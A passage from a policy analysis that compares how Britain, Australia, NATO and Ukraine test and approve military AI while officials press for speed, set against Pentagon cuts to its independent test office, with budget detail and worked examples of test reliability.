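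Money for the same fiscal year can also appear under different lines from one year's document to the next. The R-1 for 2026 listed $572.7 million for fiscal 2025 under National Security Innovation Capital and nothing under the Defense Innovation Unit's fielding line. The next year's R-1 listed $5.8 million for fiscal 2025 under National Security Innovation Capital and $576.5 million under the fielding line. Anyone using only the older document would have concluded that the unit had no fielding money in 2025.

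The test office's money could have moved in the same way. The range centre's research line would grow by $2.2 billion in 2027, nearly ten times what the office would lose, so the centre could take over the office's work on test methods. But the centre reports to Emil Michael, who is also responsible for adopting AI quickly. Moving the money there would preserve some of the testing work but not its independence.

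These gaps therefore weaken the finding about the independent office less than they weaken any claim about testing as a whole. But the finding is still based on a budget request, and Congress could approve more, as it did for 2026 when it gave the office more regular funding than the Pentagon requested.

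## How Britain, Australia, NATO and Ukraine handled the same pressure

The Pentagon cut its independent test office while the administration was also cutting costs across the government, so American evidence alone cannot show how much the argument about racing rivals mattered. Other militaries offer a comparison. British and NATO officials used similar language about rivals and speed, but they worked under different laws and institutions, and Ukraine was at war.

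### Britain's rules for dependable AI

Britain made its case for speed in June 2022. The Defence Secretary's foreword to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) described a deteriorating security environment and threats from other states. The UK government called it "imperative" not to cede adversaries "a vital advantage" in AI. Quin, the minister for defence procurement, told Parliament in *Defence AI Strategy Launch* that the strategy would help to "dramatically accelerate the adoption" of AI-enabled systems.

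The UK Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles alongside the strategy, in *Ambitious Safe and Responsible* (2022). The ministry said its approach should "enable – rather than constrain" adoption, but that it would not adopt AI for its own sake. One principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The UK Ministry of Defence turned these principles into detailed requirements in November 2024 with *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. The Pentagon's AI test manual took effect a month later. Both governments had been calling for faster adoption for years. JSP 936 opens by urging staff to embrace AI "at pace" to keep Britain's "military edge", then says that assuring Parliament and the public of safe adoption is "equally important".

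JSP 936 covers everything from language models in personnel offices to software that recognises targets, but exempts low-risk uses of common office tools. In it, "must" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. Developers must keep training, testing and verification data separate, and another team uses the verification data to check the finished model.

Testers would have to test the drone that has to recognise armoured vehicles in all the conditions in which the ministry approves its use, including realistic extremes such as heavy snow at dusk. They would also have to show that it behaves safely outside those conditions, perhaps by breaking off its attack in fog. After retraining, they must test old behaviour as well as new, because a model that learns to recognise one more type of vehicle can get worse at recognising the others, a problem engineers call catastrophic forgetting.

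| Subject | JSP 936 | American rules in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and reinforcement learning | Covered | Left out of the operational test manual |
| Retrained models | Tests must cover old and new behaviour | "Appropriate" tests for autonomous weapons |
| Conditions outside the design | Safe behaviour must be shown | Testers must plan for such conditions |
| Independent check | A separate verification team | For listed programmes, an office outside the services |
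| Requirements a project cannot meet | The project may adapt them after assessing the risk | For listed programmes, the office's Director must approve departures |

The British text is broader and in places stricter, but the American system gives more power to outsiders. Britain has no counterpart to the Pentagon's independent test office. A British verification team can be separate from the developers but still work for the organisation that wants the system.

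Neither country sets a pass mark. JSP 936 calls for confidence "commensurate with the risk" of failure, so each project decides how many trials to run. It also lets a project argue that an AI system is no riskier than the person or older system it replaces. If the comparison is with a person, testers have to measure how well people do the same job.

A model with the same average error rate as human analysts can still be more dangerous in some conditions. Suppose the analysts and the model both mistake 10 lorries in 100 for armoured vehicles over a year, but the analysts' errors are scattered while the model's all occur in snow. The model would be much worse than the analysts in a winter campaign.

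### Who approves a risky system

Every use of AI receives one of five risk ratings, from minor to critical. Minor and moderate risks stay with the service or agency concerned. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, such as the one that approves investments. Critical risks go to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers.

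A British decision aid that only advises an officer could need approval at the most senior level if its risks are high enough, whereas senior review under Directive 3000.09 depends mainly on whether a weapon selects its own targets. The UK Ministry of Defence also gives special attention to AI used in attacks and to novel or contentious uses.

But the rating depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if all the safeguards work as intended. Project teams first assess this at the outset, before they have test results. If a recogniser will make 50 false identifications in 1,000 sightings and the team assumes that operators will catch 95% of them, two or three errors remain. If operators actually catch 60%, 20 remain. An optimistic guess about operators could therefore keep a system's rating too low for senior officials to review it. Teams have to reassess when a project changes materially,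 so they could use good test results to correct the rating later.

The policy also gives projects considerable leeway. Its cover note calls it an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools did not exist yet. Teams that could not meet a requirement were to understand the risk and plan how to comply. This is a realistic way to introduce new rules, but it means a project can follow the policy for some time without having done every compulsory test, and the note sets no deadline for completing them.

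However, JSP 936 sets two firm limits. If a system presents unacceptable ethical risks, officials must halt its development or use until they can manage those risks. The ministry must also not adopt AI if the evidence is too uncertain.

### Whether British projects follow the policy

The main public evidence comes from the UK Ministry of Defence's own officials. JSP 936 created Responsible AI Senior Officers, who must each provide a yearly statement on how their part of the ministry uses AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (October 2025) summarises the first statements. Seventeen organisations, including the Army, Navy and Air Force, had named an officer.

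The report describes the work as being at a "formative stage". Every statement identified a shortage of qualified and experienced people as the most significant challenge. Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. Some technical experts supported the senior officers on top of their normal jobs. Several organisations wanted more consistent contract terms, which affect whether testers can get a supplier's data.

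The UK Ministry of Defence had foreseen the cost. Its *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) record officials saying that "Responsible AI is not free" and that budgets had to include training and technical assurance. The Pentagon's Responsible AI division also had trouble finding staff. Britain's shortage appeared in the first year of a new policy, so it is better evidence of a slow start than of a retreat.

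*Laying the Groundwork* is weak evidence about how AI systems are tested. The senior officers do not test or certify systems, and their statements are about governance. The published summary omits the number of AI projects, a breakdown by risk rating and any test results. It mentions recommendations but does not list them. Its claim that governance matches the level of AI activity may be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

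In December 2023, before JSP 936 existed, a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be ambitious, safe and responsible. In January 2025 the House of Commons Defence Committee criticised a gap between what the ministry said about AI and what it did, but the committee was mainly worried that adoption was too slow. Neither inquiry checked test records against JSP 936, and the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, does not appear to have done so since.

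A small piece of outside evidence suggests that some of the rules are hard to enforce. JSP 936 requires documents and images to state clearly if AI helped to produce them. In November 2026, Thomas reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (2026) that, according to a freedom of information response, the ministry keeps no central record of such use and leaves individual staff to verify what the AI produces. Without a record, the ministry cannot know how well staff follow the labelling rule. However, some of these documents may fall under the exemption for office tools, and a missing label on a policy paper is far less serious than a missing weapons test.

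Military aviation in Britain has a stronger check because its safety regulator sits outside the project teams. In a notice, the Military Aviation Authority (2025) said that an aircraft's safety case, the structured argument that it is safe enough to fly, should include all risks from AI and the uncertainty in any numerical estimate of them. The regulator did not prescribe a solution, because it thought none was possible yet without "architectural mitigation". That could mean ordinary software that overrides the AI, for example by refusing any command to fly below a set height.

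### Pressure on the British rules since 2025

The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for much faster buying, including contracts for some commercial technology within three months. That target covers contracting and leaves JSP 936 in place. The UK Ministry of Defence says the review also committed the ministry to world-leading innovation in autonomous systems.

Funding followed in the British government's new Defence Investment Plan. *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes*, published by Drone Wars, a group that campaigns against armed drones, lists £5 billion for drones, over £5 billion for AI and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web. These totals do not show how much will be spent on testing.

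The Digital Targeting Web is meant to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the British forces. One of its strategic principles, that "assurance, legalities, ethics and security must accelerate tempo, not constrain it", is closer to Hegseth's complaint about "blockers" than anything in JSP 936. The UK Defence Journal reported in 2026 that researchers at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank, thought this principle was based on a misunderstanding of what safeguards are for. They argued that checks are extra steps and cannot speed up an attack, just as friction cannot speed up a moving object.

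RUSI is right about a single strike, where a legal check takes time that the commander could have used. The principle makes more sense for work done in advance. If testers have already established how often the software is wrong in snow, an officer using it in those conditions does not have to guess. The AI commission in Washington made a similar argument about engineering time. But a project manager could cite the word "must" to reject any check that does not save time, even though some checks are worth the delay.

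Some of the people RUSI interviewed went further and doubted the need for rigorous legal and ethical safeguards, since Britain's enemies do not feel bound by them. This is a purer form of race framing than most official documents contain. RUSI did not report how many held this view. Its paper, *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, deals with targeting procedures more than with tests before fielding. Four defence and technology companies supported the research, though RUSI says it kept its independence.

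In *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (October 2026), Cole and Wilkinson, two critics outside the ministry, called for mandatory testing and for transparency about how the ministry carries out its policies. JSP 936 already makes many tests mandatory, but the public has no way to find out whether a project did them.

Cole and Wilkinson also describe Britain's dependence on American technology. Under JSP 936, a senior officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy before the forces use it, and teams may have to do extra checks if the supplier's evidence falls short. If the Pentagon starts testing a targeting tool less thoroughly, British buyers will have to test it themselves or accept less evidence. American decisions could therefore lower British standards in practice, even if Britain's rules stay the same.

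### Australia's weapon reviews and the AUKUS trials

Australia also adopted speed-to-field rhetoric. Its Defence Strategic Review of April 2023 warned that the country could no longer count on ten years' notice of a major conflict, and urged the military to obtain a "minimum viable capability" in the shortest possible time. The phrase echoes the "minimum viable product" of commercial software. Whether it implies less testing depends on who decides what "viable" means, since a drone that finds vehicles only in clear weather may be viable over a desert but dangerous in a monsoon.

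Australia's firmest safeguard is its treaty obligation to conduct legal reviews of new weapons under Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States is not a party to the protocol. An Australian minister therefore could not lawfully abolish the reviews to save time, whereas a US Defense Secretary has more freedom to change the American ones.

A legal review needs evidence of how the weapon behaves, such as how often the vehicle-recognising drone confuses military and civilian vehicles, and in what conditions. Australia told United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2018 and 2019 that its reviews were part of a wider system of control that ran from design and testing through training to the use of force. But Article 36 does not specify a number of trials or require countries to publish their reviews, so a hurried test could lead to a lawful but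 poorly informed review without outsiders knowing.

Australia's AI guidance has been less binding. In 2021 its defence scientists published a method for ethical AI, with a checklist and a risk matrix for projects, but did not present it as official policy. The government's 2024 policy on responsible AI in the civil service does not apply to the defence portfolio. These documents show little sign that the race argument loosened Australia's test rules, partly because few of the rules for AI were public and binding in the first place.

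Australia, Britain and the United States have tested AI together under AUKUS, their 2021 security pact. Their first joint trial of AI and autonomy took place in April 2023 at Upavon in southern England. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries worked as a group to find and track military vehicles, including tanks and self-propelled guns. Engineers exchanged AI models between the countries' systems and retrained some of the models while the drones were in flight.

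Later that year, a trial in South Australia exposed robotic vehicles to jamming, lasers and interference with satellite navigation to see whether they could continue their missions. Further trials in 2024 used AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and responding to it. The three governments shared test methods mostly by testing together, using the same targets and ground and, in the second trial, the same forms of attack. Joint tests can produce evidence that no country would get alone. For example, if an Australian model works on a British drone, its performance probably does not depend on one particular camera.

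Retraining in flight is harder to evaluate. If engineers update a model at noon, the errors testers measured that morning describe the old version. JSP 936 would require new tests of both old and new behaviour before anyone relied on the update. The American commission had advised against letting safety-critical systems learn on their own in the field. An experiment does not conflict with either, because its purpose is to find out what is possible, but its results cannot serve as approval for use.

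The governments called the trials successful and reported several firsts, but they did not publish error rates. The trials therefore show that the three militaries can test AI together, but not how well the AI worked. The trials did not replace national approval in any of the three countries.

RUSI warned that allied targeting systems may classify the same place differently, so that one force protects a building and another strikes it. A joint test could run each country's software on the same images and count the disagreements. Analysts could then study the images in dispute before a war.

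### NATO's 24 months

NATO adopted an AI strategy in October 2021 with six principles of responsible use, including reliability and governability. A July 2024 revision called for an alliance-wide network for testing and validating AI, which would draw on test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting new defence technology.

In February 2023 NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board began work on a common certification standard for responsible AI, which NATO expected to finish by the end of that year. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that the board was still developing it. The work was late well before NATO set a time limit for adopting technology, so the limit cannot have caused the delay.

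NATO made the race argument explicit in 2025. On 24 June, Euronews (2025) quoted Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, NATO's assistant secretary general for innovation, as saying, "We are in what we call a tech race." NATO's *Rapid Adoption Action Plan* (2025), which the alliance's leaders endorsed the next day, refers to the need "to win the technology adoption race".

Under the plan, members should generally take no more than 24 months from identifying a need to integrating a new product into their forces. Market research should take about three months. Once a member has found a possible solution, testing and integration together should take about 12 months. The timeline can vary with the product's maturity.

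NATO's one-year limit leaves enough time to test a small drone seriously. If integration takes half the year, testers have about 180 days. At ten trials a day, they could check for 99% reliability in six combinations of conditions. At the same rate, the Pentagon's 30-day target for new AI models would allow time for only one. The two limits apply to different things, since a language model does not need a test range, but NATO's at least explicitly reserves time for testing.

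Suppose a trial in the ninth month reveals that the drone fails under jamming, and the repair takes four months. The member would have to miss the deadline, accept the fault or restrict where the drone may fly. The plan asks for "more acceptance of some acquisition and procedural risks", which seems to mean the risk of buying something that fails or of skipping a step in the paperwork. It does not explicitly ask members to accept more danger to troops or civilians, and it requires them to respect international law and NATO's principles. But testing is also a procedure, so an official in a hurry could read "procedural risks" to include the risk of skipping tests.

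NATO also tried to increase the supply of testing. Its plan proposed permanent Innovation Ranges, where companies could repeatedly test products in realistic conditions. Seawaves reported that Estonia, Finland, Italy, Latvia, the Netherlands and Sweden had announced the first ones. The audits of American testing pointed to the same remedy, which addresses the testing shortage that slowed Replicator.

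A second idea was a set of badges for products that had passed tests or exercises, so that one member could rely on another's results. Badges could prevent a lot of duplicated work, but a buyer would need to know what each one covers, because a drone that passed tests in Italy in July may not work in Finland in January. The plan also encourages members to recognise each other's certification standards voluntarily, but it does not mention the review board's own standard for AI.

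NATO (2026) reported that by July 2026 the ranges were running as a pilot and its first task force for trying out new technology, in the Baltic, had finished its initial round. The update does not mention the badges or give the number of products adopted within 24 months. An official told reporters that the target was achievable, according to the UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable*. It is too early to check that, because a need identified when leaders endorsed the plan would not reach the 24-month limit until June 2027.

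NATO has little power to loosen or tighten its members' tests. The plan says that members develop almost all of their weapons nationally and are responsible for carrying out the plan themselves. It qualifies nearly every deadline with the phrase "in general". The alliance's documents are therefore good evidence of what 32 governments were willing to sign, but they reveal little about what those governments' testers do.

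### Ukraine's approvals and combat feedback

Ukraine has shortened approval the most. In peacetime, a new weapon would go through lengthy state trials before the armed forces adopted it. During the war, the Defence Ministry has given drones a shorter check of their main characteristics and then codified them, which means entering them in the military's catalogue so that the state can buy them and supply them to troops. Units also receive drones from volunteers or buy their own, and some of these reach the front without central approval.

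Much of the testing then happens in combat. Brave1, a government agency set up in 2023 to support defence technology, connects makers with front-line units, which report faults directly. Under a related scheme, units upload video of their strikes, earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for new equipment. Makers get more orders when troops choose their drones. In July 2025 Brave1 also invited foreign companies to have their products tested at the front.

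Combat use has strengths as a test, because the users are ordinary soldiers, the enemy is adapting, and the jamming is the kind the drone must survive. Operational testers are meant to imitate these conditions under American law. Trials are also plentiful. If Ukrainian forces use 10,000 cheap systems a month, as some 2023 estimates suggested, they use 299 in less than a day.

A count of hits doesn't measure reliability. Suppose units fly one drone on 100 missions and record 40 hits, and fly another on 50 missions and record 30. The first earns more points, although the second hits its target more often (60% against 40%). To compare them fairly, somebody has to record every launch, including those where the drone vanished. Troops under fire have little time to do that, and nobody may know whether a lost drone was jammed, ran out of power or flew at a decoy.

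The scheme is even worse at finding attacks on the wrong target. Units have a reason to upload successful strikes but no reason to upload a strike on a civilian van. A single unit may also never encounter an error that occurs once in 1,000 missions. In a peacetime test, officials would place lorries and buses among the targets to see what the drone did, but in combat they learn about such mistakes only if someone investigates. Cole and Wilkinson cite reports of a fully autonomous Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. That case is not evidence about Ukraine's approvals, but a record of successful strikes would miss that kind of failure.

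Most Ukrainian drones have also been fairly simple, with a person steering them for most or all of the flight. Quick approval is easier to defend for these than for software that selects targets, because a weak battery in a piloted drone means the unit loses the drone, while an autonomous drone that recognises targets poorly can attack the wrong people.

Cole and Wilkinson report that in August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs, and that it will train its own military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data. Real images of camouflaged, damaged and moving vehicles could make the models much better, but they could also make the tests misleading. If testers take the verification images from the same flights as the training images, a model may score well because it was trained on nearly identical pictures. JSP 936 recommends collecting verification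 data separately where possible. British testers would also need images from places unlike eastern Ukraine, such as northern Norway.

The war explains Ukraine's approach better than an arms race does. Russian forces were already attacking, so officials did not have to argue that a rival might gain an advantage in a few years. Commanders could count the casualties that a month's delay caused. Ukraine is therefore a poor precedent for a country at peace, which has time to run the trials that Ukraine could not wait for.

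### Did any ally cut independent testing?

None of the four appears to have made a cut like the Pentagon's.

| Case | Language of speed | What happened to the test rules | Independent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Adversaries must not gain "a vital advantage" | New compulsory rules in 2024 | Separate teams and safety regulators; no known cut |
| Australia | Minimum viable capability in the shortest time | Treaty duty to review weapons stayed | Little public evidence |
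| NATO | "Technology adoption race" | A 12-month target for testing and integration; new ranges | Left to members |
| Ukraine | Immediate need in war | Shorter approval for drones | Combat feedback replaced much of it |

Britain is the most useful comparison because it used much of the same rhetoric and many of the same suppliers as the United States, and its officials also believed that AI would decide future wars. Yet it wrote its most demanding test rules for AI more than two years after declaring that it had to speed up. The United States did the same between 2021 and December 2024. The two countries diverged in 2025, when the race argument was already several years old in both. The difference was a new administration in Washington, which wanted a smaller bureaucracy and had already decided that oversight was part of the problem.

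This suggests that framing AI as a race does not by itself lead a government to cut its testers. It seems to be more a justification that officials use for different goals. The AI commission used it to ask for more testing, NATO used it to ask for test ranges and a deadline, and Hegseth used it in January 2026 to attack "blockers".

The comparison with the United States should not carry too much weight, because some of the apparent difference may come from how much outsiders can see. The United States had a large, separate and well-documented test office, so a cut there was easy to notice. Britain has no such office, so it could move ten experienced testers from verification to development without any public document having to record the change. American evidence also comes from auditors and hostile senators, while most of the British evidence comes from the ministry that wrote the policy.

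The allies may also have faced less pressure so far. A minority of the British organisations that reported in 2025 were not yet using AI. Strict rules are easier to keep when few projects have to meet them. The real trial of JSP 936 will come when the Digital Targeting Web or a large drone order reaches a deadline before its test results are ready.

The comparison also doesn't show that the race argument had no effect. The principle behind the Digital Targeting Web and NATO's call to accept procedural risk both put testers under pressure to show that they save time. That pressure could lead to smaller tests or more generous assumptions without any formal cut to testing, and the public records of Britain, Australia and NATO would not reveal it.
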